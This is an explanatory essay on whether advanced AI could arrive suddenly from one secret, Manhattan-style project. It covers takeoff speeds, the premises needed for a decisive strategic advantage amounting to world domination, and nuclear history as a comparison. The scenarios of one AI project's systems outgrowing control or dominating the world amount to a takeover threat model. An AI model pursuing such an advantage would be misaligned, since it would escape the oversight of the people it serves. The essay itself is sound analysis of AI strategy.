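# Could One Secret Project Build Advanced AI First? The Manhattan Project Analogy and the Speed of AI Takeoff

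## The argument and its terms

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. It started in 1942, spent about $2 billion in then-current dollars, and had two types of working weapon three years later. Most people outside the project first heard of an atomic bomb when one destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945. Some writers on artificial intelligence have used the project as a model for how very capable AI might arrive from one place and with little warning.

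*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) describes other observers' view that AI research is at about the stage nuclear physics had reached in the 1930s. If so, one actor with enough money could mount an enormous engineering effort and reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as humans at every kind of mental work, much sooner than its rivals expect. Levin and Maas note the usual reply that AI researchers have an open culture, whereas the bomb's builders worked under military secrecy, and that the science of general intelligence is less mature than nuclear physics was just before the Manhattan Project. They add that neither difference is necessarily permanent.

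Part of this disagreement is about AI and part of it is about words, above all "takeoff" and "sudden".

### Takeoff

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A takeoff is fast if it lasts days to months, too short for the rest of the world to respond. It is gradual if weaker systems visibly change the world before the strongest ones exist. A gradual takeoff may still take only a few years.

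Other writers define fast and slow takeoff differently, which makes the literature confusing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied much of the vocabulary, defines the speeds by how long the takeoff lasts. As Katja Grace summarises it in *Superintelligence 6* (2014), a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, uses economic growth instead. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, so Christiano's "slow" takeoff would include the fastest growth the world economy has ever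 had. The essay *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* criticises this usage and proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

A gradual takeoff can still be fast. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* gives the researcher Tom Davidson's estimate that it will take about three years to go from AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that.

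The speed of a takeoff does not determine how many groups lead it. In a single-project takeoff, often called a "local" takeoff in the literature, one group's AI pulls far ahead of everyone else's. In a distributed takeoff, many groups advance at about the same pace. Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020) describes the positions of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson, who debated the subject in 2008. Yudkowsky expected a single system to outgrow the world's capacity to control it. Hanson thought no project would get that far ahead of the others, but he still expected a fast takeoff to be possible, arguing that machine intelligence could make the economy double on a timescale of months.

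The prize in a single-project takeoff is what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, gives his definition as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. That is a good deal more than being first, and more than having built the best AI. Grace points out that all the copies of one AI could together outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone such an advantage, because different owners might direct different copies, as usually happens with new technologies.

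### Four meanings of "sudden"

The claim that AI could arrive suddenly, as the atomic bomb did, may mean any of four things: that the news would surprise outsiders, that performance would jump far above its past trend, that AI would go from human level to far beyond it in a short time, or that the first project would finish long before the second.

The jump is the most exactly defined of these terms. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* calls an advance a discontinuity if it raises some measure substantially above what past progress would predict, and measures its size by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate. In its example, computer chess made a bit over five years of progress at once in 2007. Debaters often conflate such a jump with fast but continuous progress, and *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* aims to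 distinguish the two.

An invented example shows that the four don't always go together. Suppose two laboratories, Alder and Birch, build programs that design industrial catalysts, and the industry scores each program by how many usable designs it produces in a month. A good human team scores 1,000, and no team could come close to 100,000. The two programs are equally good, and their scores have doubled every year since records began.

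A secret project can surprise outsiders even if progress is steady and no one has a lead. In this example, both laboratories stop publishing results at a score of 250, and the public assumes they have failed. Four years later, both reveal their programs on the same morning, each scoring 4,000. Outsiders are astonished, but the laboratories' own records show that scores kept doubling every year, as before. Neither laboratory is ahead, and going from 1,000 to 100,000 will take almost seven years.

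Now suppose that both programs publish everything, and that a university announces years in advance that it will open a public database of chemical measurements, which should make design much easier. On the day it opens, both programs go from 50 to 800. That is four years of progress in a day, a clear discontinuity, but everybody knew it was coming. The yearly doubling then resumes, so the later climb from 1,000 to 100,000 is as slow as before, and the programs stay level.

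A climb can be short without a jump if the trend itself is steep. In this example, scores have doubled every month in public view, rising from 1 to about 1,000 in ten months. Both programs then go from 1,000 to 100,000 together in under seven months, as anyone could have predicted by extending the trend.

A large gap is the easiest to isolate. If scores again double every year and Birch starts three years late, Alder's score is always eight times Birch's. The gap surprises nobody, neither score departs from its trend, and the whole process takes years.

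The four interact. A six-month lead means scores higher by a factor of about 1.4 if scores double yearly, and by a factor of 64 if they double monthly. Takeoff speed matters so much to Bostrom's question of who wins because a faster takeoff turns the same head start in time into a much larger lead in ability.

Whether there was a jump can also depend on what one measures. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15, the only result is a paper in a minor journal, but the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes beyond recognition. The AI's IQ grows without a break, while its effects on the world would show an enormous jump. Gradualists and people who believe in sudden change could both cite this AI as proof.

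### The premises

The strong version of the analogy claims that one hidden project could produce AI suddenly in all four senses, and come away with a decisive strategic advantage. To get there it needs something like the following:

1. At some point the remaining work is engineering that money can buy.
2. One group does that work and outpaces the rest of the world.
3. The group stays hidden while it does so.
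4. Rivals cannot quickly copy the result.
5. The result is a jump in ability, or it improves itself fast enough to act like one.

Premise 1 makes it worth starting a crash programme, a very large, urgent effort that spends money to save time. Premise 3 concerns the project's existence and progress, and premise 4 concerns its methods and products. A government could publicly announce an AI project and still guard its methods well. But even a perfectly hidden project gains little if other groups soon have the same idea, so "copy" in premise 4 must also cover independent rediscovery.

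Bostrom's model, as Grace summarizes it, helps explain the second half of premise 5. In the model, a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to "optimization power" (the effort going into improving the system) divided by "recalcitrance" (how hard it is to improve). At first that effort comes from people. Past a point Bostrom calls the crossover, most of it comes from the AI, and a smarter AI contributes more. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and the difficulty stays constant, intelligence doubles at regular intervals. The intervals shrink if improvements become easier, and growth slows if they become harder quickly enough. AI Impacts notes that no single step need be a discontinuity, since each is only a little faster than the one before. But if growth accelerated fast enough, outside observers would hardly notice the difference between this process and a discontinuity.

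The argument needs all five premises to be true. If, for illustration, each had a 70 per cent chance conditional on the ones before it, the chance of all five being true would be about 17 per cent. Some of the premises also make others less likely. Spending on the scale of premise 1 makes the secrecy in premise 3 harder to maintain. According to Grace's summary, Bostrom makes a related point that very large projects might be easy to monitor, while small ones designed for secrecy from the outset could be hard to trace.

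Many people who invoke the bomb want to conclude something weaker, and then they can shed premises:

- That a government could get advanced AI years earlier by paying for it requires only premise 1. Its rivals might do the same, at the same time and in the open.
- That the world could be taken by surprise requires premise 3 and a project that succeeds. Two hidden projects running level would surprise the world just as well.
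- That one project could hold a useful lead requires premises 2 and 4. It can do without secrecy about the project's existence, and without any jump.
- That the takeoff could be fast requires only premise 5, which is compatible with many groups going through it together.

A decisive strategic advantage is harder to argue for. It requires premises 2 and 4 and, in practice, some form of premise 5, because an ordinary lead rarely amounts to world domination. Premise 3 also matters because other states could respond to a project they saw coming. If large powers anticipate an explosive takeoff, Bostrom expects them to consider monitoring the people involved or taking control of the project.

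The argument can also do without Premise 1, though it then loses most of its resemblance to the Manhattan Project. In the typical "local explosion" that Hanson describes in *The Age of Em*, which Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, a small team starts with resources that are tiny on a global scale and finds one big innovation in the architecture of its AI. Such a team needs a very good idea but not government backing.

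### Who uses the analogy, and who objects

The best-known people to make the comparison rely on different premises. Bostrom looked at earlier technological races, including those for the atomic bomb and space flight, and found that leaders were typically a few months to a few years ahead. He argued that a fast enough takeoff could turn such a lead into a decisive strategic advantage. Levin and Maas argued that AI research might one day reach the position of nuclear physics in 1942, when the main theory was in place and a huge budget could pay for the remaining work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *IV. The Project*, part of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and that a lead of months could decide a war.

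Only some of this involves a hidden project. Aschenbrenner expects Congress to appropriate trillions for chips and power, which it could not do secretly. He relies instead on premise 5, because he expects AI systems to automate AI research and improve very rapidly, and on premise 4, because he doubts that private companies could keep China from stealing the finished models. The rest of his case for a government project concerns who should command the technology, how to keep it under control, and how to keep relations between states stable while it arrives.

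Critics also dispute only some of the premises. Hanson disputes premises 3 and 5 in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), where he writes that very uneven technical advances are rare and that powerful technologies rarely stay secret within one project for long. Christiano, in a guest contribution to Grace's *Superintelligence 7*, disputes premises 2 and 4, arguing that technologies usually spread and that a small group with an edge still does research more slowly than everyone else combined. Joseph Martin and Marta Halina reject premise 1 in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019), because the bomb's builders started with settled physics and a clearly defined problem, and AI researchers had neither.

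People often use "Manhattan Project for AI" to mean "spend a lot, and hurry", without making an argument of this kind. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) mentions that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". The US Department of Energy has called on social media for a "new Manhattan Project" to win the AI race, a call that Common Dreams attacked in *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI*. People were making the comparison before the current AI boom, and about projects outside AI. *Scientific American* has carried a plea to stop comparing every Big Science project to the bomb. Martin and Halina suspect that these appeals use the name to borrow the authority of a famous success and discourage close questions about cost.

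Levin and Maas say explicitly that the essential similarities between an AI sprint and the Manhattan Project would be massive funding and strategic urgency. They allow that the work could be spread across many sites and done partly by private companies. A project can have both funding and urgency without being secret or sudden. The Apollo programme was urgent, and at its peak it took roughly 0.4 per cent of American output, about the same share as the Manhattan Project had, yet NASA broadcast its Moon missions on live television.

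## How the atomic bomb was built, kept secret and copied

In December 1938 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered that neutrons can split uranium atoms, a process called fission. Six and a half years later the United States had a working bomb. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) divides this period into three stages: about half a year in which the US government did nothing serious, three years in which it spent about $15 million, and three years in which it spent more than a hundred times as much.

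The slow start was partly an administrative accident. In 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs, and he set up a Uranium Committee. According to the official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the committee's first recommendations that autumn included buying 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide. In 1941 British scientists concluded in the secret MAUD report that a uranium bomb was feasible. They sent a copy to Washington, where the committee's head filed it without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian working on the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had replied. He and the American physicist Ernest Lawrence then lobbied for a much bigger effort. That effort got under way in September 1942, when General Leslie Groves took charge with very high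 priority for wartime supplies.

### What the money bought

The American programme spent $1.83 billion up to August 1945, or about $30 billion in 2016 dollars. Its annual spending peaked in 1944 at about 0.4 per cent of US GDP. In June 1944 it employed just over 125,000 people, almost one in every thousand Americans. Ord calculates that the whole programme cost only as much as nine days of American war spending, and the country spent more on small arms.

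All research, including the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bombs, took only 8 per cent of the money. Oak Ridge, the site of the uranium plants, took 60 per cent, and Hanford, where reactors made plutonium, took another 20.

Oak Ridge cost so much because a uranium bomb needs uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest. Separating it took vast plants and a great deal of labour. The bomb itself was fairly easy to design, since it used a gun barrel to fire one piece of uranium-235 into another. A reactor makes plutonium out of ordinary uranium, and chemists can extract it at much lower cost. But a plutonium bomb was harder to design, because the plutonium contained an impurity that would have set off the reaction too early in a gun-type bomb. The designers instead had to crush a ball of plutonium with precisely shaped explosive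 charges, a technique called implosion. Ord doubts that implosion would have been ready in time without the experts John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky.

He calls these two sorts of work "insight" and "grind". Insight is sudden progress by highly talented people, such as a theoretical breakthrough. Grind is steady progress from large amounts of money or less skilled labour. Separating uranium was mostly grind, while implosion needed a lot of insight. The budget understates how much insight mattered, because scientists were cheap to hire but very scarce. No country could have added many first-rate physicists in six and a half years, whatever it paid. The United States already had a large network of well-funded universities, and Hitler had driven out many of Europe's best scientists.

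The project's managers didn't know which method would work, so they usually paid for several at once so that some could fail without causing a delay. Boaz Barak (2023), in *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"*, attributes most of the cost to this hurry and points out that many countries later built bombs, or got close, for much less. The project also survived two errors that might have ended it on a fixed budget. It gave up on centrifuges, which small teams got working after the war with fairly minor changes, and which turned out to be about 50 times as efficient as the other ways of separating uranium. The MAUD report had also put the price of a uranium plant at $20 million, but the American plants cost more than 40 times that.

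### Why the other programmes failed

Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan also had atomic programmes during the war, and Ord treats these and the American programme as something of a natural experiment. The experiment is a loose one, because the British gave their results to the Americans, the Soviets stole from both, and the United States was both the only country that spent heavily and the only one whose factories were out of reach of enemy bombers.

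The other countries that failed to build a bomb during the war lacked industry, scientists or uranium. Britain led on theory for a time but had no industry to spare, and in 1943 it sent its scientists to join the Americans. Japan had about 100 researchers and too little uranium. The Soviet programme lost its priority when Germany invaded in 1941. It restarted in 1943 with about 20 scientists and a couple of tonnes of uranium, though a graphite reactor needed about 50 tonnes.

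The Soviets had also made a mistake about reactors. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Soviet physicists considered only an even mixture of uranium and moderator, and concluded in 1940 that this would require enriched uranium, which they could not make. Szilard and Enrico Fermi, an Italian physicist at Columbia University, had realised in July 1939 that an even mixture was wasteful, and Szilard soon found that lumps of uranium spaced in a lattice would work much better. After Soviet spies reported in 1943 that the Americans and British were working on reactors with natural uranium, Soviet physicists found the lattice almost immediately. German physicists mostly used layers, and first tried a lattice in February 1945. The lattice brought them very close to a self-sustaining reaction a few weeks before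 Allied troops arrived.

The Americans made mistakes of this kind too. For two years they considered only a bomb that used slow neutrons, which would have fizzled, until the British told them it had to use fast ones. The Germans had no ally to correct their mistakes.

The best-known mistake, which concerns graphite, may not have been much of a mistake. In the usual story, which Ord repeats, German scientists mismeasured how many neutrons graphite absorbs, ruled it out as a moderator, and had to rely on heavy water from a single Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) reexamined the German reports and simulated the experiment with modern data.

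The physicist Walther Bothe made the measurement in January 1941, using the purest graphite that German industry produced in quantity. He found an absorption of 9.2 millibarns, the unit for how readily a material captures neutrons. He then burned some of the graphite to see how much of the absorption came from impurities. The ash accounted for only 1.7 millibarns, so he attributed the other 7.5 to carbon itself. The true figure for carbon is about 3.2. Much of the difference came from boron, a strong absorber of neutrons, which had escaped as the graphite burned. Within the same two weeks, Fermi burned American graphite and was puzzled to find less than half the boron he expected.

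Bothe was therefore wrong about carbon, but according to Park and colleagues he was right that German graphite was unsuitable for a reactor. By their corrected figures, its neutron absorption cross-section was 7.7 millibarns, against 4.1 for the graphite the Americans made for Fermi's first reactor. About two thirds of the improvement in American graphite came from an unusually pure petroleum coke that a Pennsylvania firm happened to use, and the rest came from hotter furnaces. Germany's imports of American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940, and its steel industry was desperate for coke of any kind. The method of removing boron from graphite with chlorine did not exist until 1947. If Park and colleagues are right, the Germans could have learned from a better measurement that pure carbon was a good moderator, but they would still have had no way to make it pure enough.

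### What secrecy achieved

Szilard was trying to keep nuclear physics secret years before there was a bomb project. He thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, patented it in 1934, and gave the patent to the British Admiralty so that it would stay secret. Katja Grace later studied his efforts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk. MIRI's summary of her conclusions, *New report* (2015), says that it is unclear whether Szilard meant the patent to hide the technology or to bring it to the military's attention, and that it did neither.

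Before the discovery of fission, only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau are known to have thought of a neutron chain reaction. After news of fission spread, Fermi, Robert Oppenheimer and the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie each thought of it independently within about a week. Szilard had wanted to ask Fermi to keep quiet, but he recalls in *Reminiscences* that he caught a cold and spent a week or ten days in bed with a fever. By the time he recovered, Fermi had already talked about the idea at a private meeting in Washington.

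The number of neutrons each fission releases could still be kept secret, since nobody had yet measured it. A chain reaction works only if that number is high enough for each fission to cause more than one further fission. The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, found that only two groups were doing the difficult experiment, Fermi and Szilard's at Columbia and Joliot-Curie's in Paris. In February 1939 Szilard wrote to Paris suggesting secrecy and promised to cable if the Americans agreed on it. Fermi, whose first answer to Szilard's proposal had been "Nuts!", wrote to Paris two days later and didn't mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and in March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

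Szilard kept trying, because the exact number of neutrons per fission was still unpublished. His friends won over the other American group working on fission neutrons, the editor of the main American physics journal and two leading British physicists. Fermi had agreed to go along with the majority. Early in April the French replied that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". They had seen a press report that an American laboratory had already announced the result, but the report described a different, harmless result. They also wanted the credit, which would help them raise money, and they doubted that everyone else would keep such an unusual pact. On 22 April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true number is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their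 governments, which began official research. Weart thinks the paper may have had the same effect in the Soviet Union.

Secrecy might have gained some time here, since several people had the idea at once but few could do the measurement. But any one group could end the secrecy, and one of them did.

Szilard was more successful in 1940. He persuaded Fermi's superior to hold back the measurement of carbon, and Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper explaining how a reactor could make plutonium. When two Berkeley physicists published the first step towards plutonium that June, other scientists protested. Within weeks the physicist Gregory Breit had organised a voluntary system, without government involvement, in which journals sent him papers on fission before printing them.

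It is hard to show that these later efforts slowed anyone down much. Weart believes publishing the carbon measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war, but Park and colleagues' findings make that less likely. Soviet physicists also published a correct measurement of graphite in a prominent American journal in 1940, and the Germans don't seem to have noticed. The Germans worked out the idea of a plutonium bomb in July 1940, and the British in early 1941. Of the three, only the Soviets learned it from a spy, in 1943. MIRI's summary concludes that Szilard probably slowed the German programme in expectation, but that this may not have mattered much, because the programme fell far behind for other reasons.

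Secrecy also gave the Soviets evidence of the project. The Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that Americans had stopped publishing on fission and that nobody was citing his own discovery in the field, and he concluded that they must be working on a bomb. Ord dates the Soviets' inference to 1940. Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, dates Flerov's inference to 1942, which fits better with Flerov's April 1942 letter to Stalin about uranium.

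Barak goes further and describes the project as secret from the public but known to America's adversaries, including Germany. Wellerstein's evidence suggests that it stayed largely hidden from Germany, the enemy it was meant to beat. After the war the British held ten German nuclear scientists at a country house called Farm Hall and secretly recorded them. When they heard about Hiroshima, most of those who spoke did not believe it, and Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist among them, insisted at first that the bomb had nothing to do with atoms. Early in 1945 the Germans had sent technical questions about uranium to an agent in the United States who was under FBI control. They asked where the Americans were making heavy water, apparently unaware that huge graphite reactors were already running at Hanford. Some German officials may have known more than the scientists did, and not everyone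 at Farm Hall spoke.

The bomb project did not stay hidden from the Soviet Union, an ally. John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941, at about the time American scientists first saw the report. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who went to Los Alamos with the British mission, gave the Soviets a very detailed description of the implosion bomb. One Soviet estimate put the material from spies at 10,000 typewritten pages in total. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviets one to two years.

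The Soviets read open sources just as closely. In August 1945 the Americans published the Smyth Report, partly to show which facts scientists could now discuss and which they still had to keep secret. The first version contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, which the authorities had meant to leave out, so they removed the sentence from the second. Soviet readers compared the two versions sentence by sentence and learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

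### The secret that a bomb was possible

In Ord's view, one of the most important secrets was that an atomic bomb could be built. For years nobody knew whether building one would take a practical amount of effort or an absurd one. In 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin published an estimate of 44 tons of uranium for a bomb, or 13 tons with a shell to reflect neutrons. In February 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Britain, estimated "a pound or two" of uranium-235. The Hiroshima bomb used 64 kilograms of enriched uranium. With estimates this far apart, a government could easily have spent a great deal of money without getting a bomb.

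Ord compares the decision to start a bomb programme with an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays and only the winner gets the prize. Suppose a government would pay $5 billion for a bomb, and a serious attempt costs $2 billion. If it thinks the attempt has a 20 per cent chance of working, the attempt is worth only $1 billion to it, and it should stay out. Once another country has exploded a bomb, the chance looks close to 100 per cent and the attempt is worth nearly $5 billion, even if the government has learned nothing about how to build one.

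The Soviet Union increased its effort in 1942, after spies reported that the Americans, British and Germans were all working on a bomb, and increased it enormously after Hiroshima. Knowing that a bomb was feasible can't explain the whole increase, because Hiroshima also showed Stalin that a rival had the weapon and would use it, which would have been reason enough to hurry.

Germany shows what could happen without this knowledge. In the winter of 1941–42 the German army decided that atomic research was justified only if it was certain to lead to an application in the foreseeable future. An army review in February 1942 concluded that the research would not be decisive soon enough, and the work passed to the civilian education ministry. Ord thinks that good information about the American programme in 1942 would very likely have made the Germans expand theirs instead. But they would still have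 been short of coke and scientists.

The Americans could keep this secret only until they used the bomb.

### How long the Soviet Union took

The United States tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, just over four years later. Almost every American forecaster had expected it to take longer. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, collected their predictions:

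| Forecaster | Date of forecast | When the Soviets would have a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| General Groves | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965, if they worked in complete secrecy |
| Leo Szilard | October 1945 | About 1951 |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | Perhaps 1947 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, possibly not before 1970 |
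| CIA | September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 |

People with more access to secrets tended to make worse forecasts. Groves knew that the Americans and British had quietly bought up 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, and he knew better than anyone how much industry a bomb required. Gordin thinks Groves was right about these obstacles, which slowed the Soviets more than the physics did. But Groves missed that Stalin could force a ruined economy to build a bomb at the expense of everything else. None of these forecasts explicitly allowed for spying. If spying saved the Soviets one or two years, they would have needed five or six without it, which is about what Szilard, Bethe and Seitz predicted.

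People who estimated five years in 1945 were still estimating five years in 1947 and 1949. Many never specified whether they meant a working reactor, a first test or a usable stockpile.

Spying gave the Soviets much of the knowledge they needed to design a bomb, but saved them very little of the work of building one. They had a detailed description of a working bomb by October 1945, and still needed almost four more years to find the uranium, build the reactors and make the plutonium. The Americans had taken three years from the start of heavy spending, without a design to copy. Britain took until 1952 to test a bomb, France until 1960 and China until 1964.

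### The race with Germany

Many of the scientists joined the project because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Frisch and Peierls argued in 1940 that no shelter could protect people from such a weapon, and that the best answer to a German bomb would be the threat of using another. Frisch later explained why he had not dropped the subject: "We were at war, and the idea was reasonably obvious." He thought some German had probably had the same idea.

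He was right about that. The German war office had started a secret nuclear project in the spring of 1939, and in April 1942 a German experimental reactor produced more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before an American one did. Germany could also have afforded a bomb, since it spent more on its V-2 rocket than the Americans spent on theirs. But after the army's decision in 1942, the work never grew into an industrial programme. The Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb* says that by the end of that year the Germans had decided a bomb was unlikely to succeed, while the Manhattan Project's leaders still feared that a German bomb would.

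The Allies repeatedly attacked the Norwegian heavy-water plant, but they did surprisingly little spying on the German programme until after the Normandy landings. A British agent may have told them much earlier that Germany had decided to give up on a bomb. *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects* describes a claim in Arnold Kramish's book *The Griffin* (1986) that Paul Rosbaud, a spy for MI6, reported the decision, but the evidence for it is thin.

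Without information, the scientists assumed the worst. After Fermi's reactor started in December 1942, some realised that the Germans might have been running one for years and might have stored enough radioactive material to poison Allied food supplies. By mid-1943 several leading physicists were frightened enough to begin working out how to make such poisons themselves. They stopped after choosing the best isotopes, when further analysis suggested that the Germans were unlikely to attempt such an attack.

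Ord considers the race reasonable given what the Allies knew, and he thinks a German bomb was a serious danger even with hindsight. He also thinks signs of American work sped up the German programme slightly. Better information about the Germans might have hurried the Americans before 1942, when it would have shown an active rival, and slowed them afterwards, when it would have shown that the Germans had largely given up. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail.

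Germany surrendered in May 1945, about ten weeks before the first test. The project carried on, and the Americans used its bombs against Japan, whose own atomic programme had never come close to building one.

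## Whether the bomb was a sudden advance, and whether AI advances that way

The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki weighed a little under 5 tonnes and exploded with the force of about 21,000 tonnes of TNT. In 1940, nobody had made an explosive even twice as powerful as TNT by weight. The bomb was one of the most abrupt advances in the history of technology in power by weight, but it may not have been any cheaper than earlier explosives for the same explosive power.

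### Power per kilogram

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the atomic bomb's jump in explosive power per kilogram equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. It measures power by the "relative effectiveness factor", the mass of TNT needed to match one kilogram of the explosive. Gunpowder had a factor of 0.5 in about 800 AD. Hexanitrobenzene, the best chemical explosive before the bomb, reached 1.85 in 1942, and the Nagasaki bomb reached about 4,500 in 1945.

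The calculation assumes that earlier progress was exponential. Between 800 and 1942 the best score rose by a factor of 3.7, or 1.89 doublings, so each doubling took about 605 years. The bomb then scored about 2,430 times as high as hexanitrobenzene, a gain of 11.25 doublings. That gain would have taken about 6,805 years at the old rate but took three, so the jump was equal to roughly 6,800 years of earlier progress.

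The exact figure is unreliable because it depends on the curve fitted to very few points. A straight line through the same two early points gives 3.8 million years, while an exponential that leaves out gunpowder still gives more than 3,000 years. AI Impacts also counts the whole weight of the bomb but only the explosive in the older weapons, so it understates the jump somewhat.

### Power per dollar

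The same study compares what the explosions cost, in roughly 2014 dollars:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early plutonium bomb, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| Early plutonium bombs, with the cost of the Manhattan Project shared among them | $111,000 |
| 3,000 weapons the United States planned in 2013 | $400 |

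So the first atomic bombs were probably slightly worse value than TNT, and far worse if development costs are included. These are rough numbers. The $16,800 figure comes from a conversation just before take-off for Nagasaki, when an admiral asked the pilot what the bomb cost and the pilot answered about $25 million. The prices for TNT and ammonium nitrate cover only the explosive, which makes the older bombs look cheaper than they were. AI Impacts found too few early prices to work out a trend, so it could not convert any change in cost into years of progress at the earlier rate.

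Cost per ton is also an imperfect measure of what matters to an air force, because it leaves out the planes and crews. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, points out that these seem to have cost much more than the bombs they carried. A few hundred bombers burned much of Tokyo in one night in March 1945, and a single bomber destroyed Hiroshima that August. Measured by the number of bombers needed to destroy a city, the atomic bomb was still a sudden jump, though by a factor of hundreds instead of thousands.

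Grace suggests two reasons why progress might usually be smoother on the measures people care about most. First, people look hard for small improvements on those measures, and there are usually plenty to find. Second, people tend to start a project as soon as it becomes worth the money, so a project that is a great bargain this year was probably a decent one last year, and somebody would have done it then. Grace admits that the bomb fits the second explanation badly. Nobody had turned down a less cost-effective atomic bomb, because until a few years earlier hardly any physicist thought one was possible.

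### Fermi's reactor

Many people who compare AI with the bomb mean a different kind of suddenness. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses the example of Fermi's first reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium in Chicago. Whether a chain of fissions grew in the pile depended on its multiplication factor, k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. A chain dies out if k is below one and grows if k is above one.

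On 2 December 1942 Fermi's team pulled a neutron-absorbing control rod out of the pile a few inches at a time. After each pull the radiation rose and then levelled off. In mid-afternoon Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said that this time the radiation would keep climbing. It did, with k at 1.0006.

Each round of fission multiplies the number of neutrons by k. With k at 1.0006, the number doubles every 1,155 rounds. The radiation doubled every two minutes, so the average round took about a tenth of a second. The team let the pile run for 28 minutes, long enough for 14 doublings, or a 16,384-fold increase. With k at 0.9994, only 0.12 per cent lower, the same number of rounds would have reduced a burst of neutrons to one part in 16,000. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that if k had risen another 0.65 per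 cent or so, the reaction would have run out of control.

Yudkowsky asks what the equivalent of k might be for an AI that improves itself. If each improvement makes possible, on average, slightly fewer than one further improvement of the same size, the process fizzles out. If it makes possible slightly more than one, the process takes off, so two AIs that look almost identical could have entirely different futures. He calls the analogy inexact, because a reactor repeats the same reaction and an AI would have to invent something new each time. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* also questions the analogy, because a reactor constantly loses neutrons but a self-improving AI keeps its improvements, so it can go on improving without first crossing a threshold. Whether its improvements would then come faster or slower depends on research feedback, meaning how much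 AI speeds up AI research.

Fermi's reactor also gave more warning than the analogy suggests. Below the threshold, each stray neutron sets off a chain of 1/(1−k) fissions on average. That is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99, and almost 1,700 when it is 0.9994. The readings therefore climbed more and more steeply as the pile grew, and Fermi could calculate that it would become critical between its 56th and 57th layers. But he needed a theory to interpret the readings. This is the main point of *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, which argues that nobody understands AI nearly as well as Fermi understood his reactor.

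### The gap between chemistry and the nucleus

In *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015), Grace argues that the threshold in a reactor has little to do with the 7,000-year jump, though the two are easy to confuse. Chemical explosives also work by chain reaction, so the chain reaction cannot be what set the bomb apart. The need for a critical mass also cannot explain why nobody built weaker atomic bombs in earlier centuries, since nobody knew about fission then. Even if the bomb's power had grown gradually from 1938 until 1945, explosives would still have made about a thousand years of progress every year.

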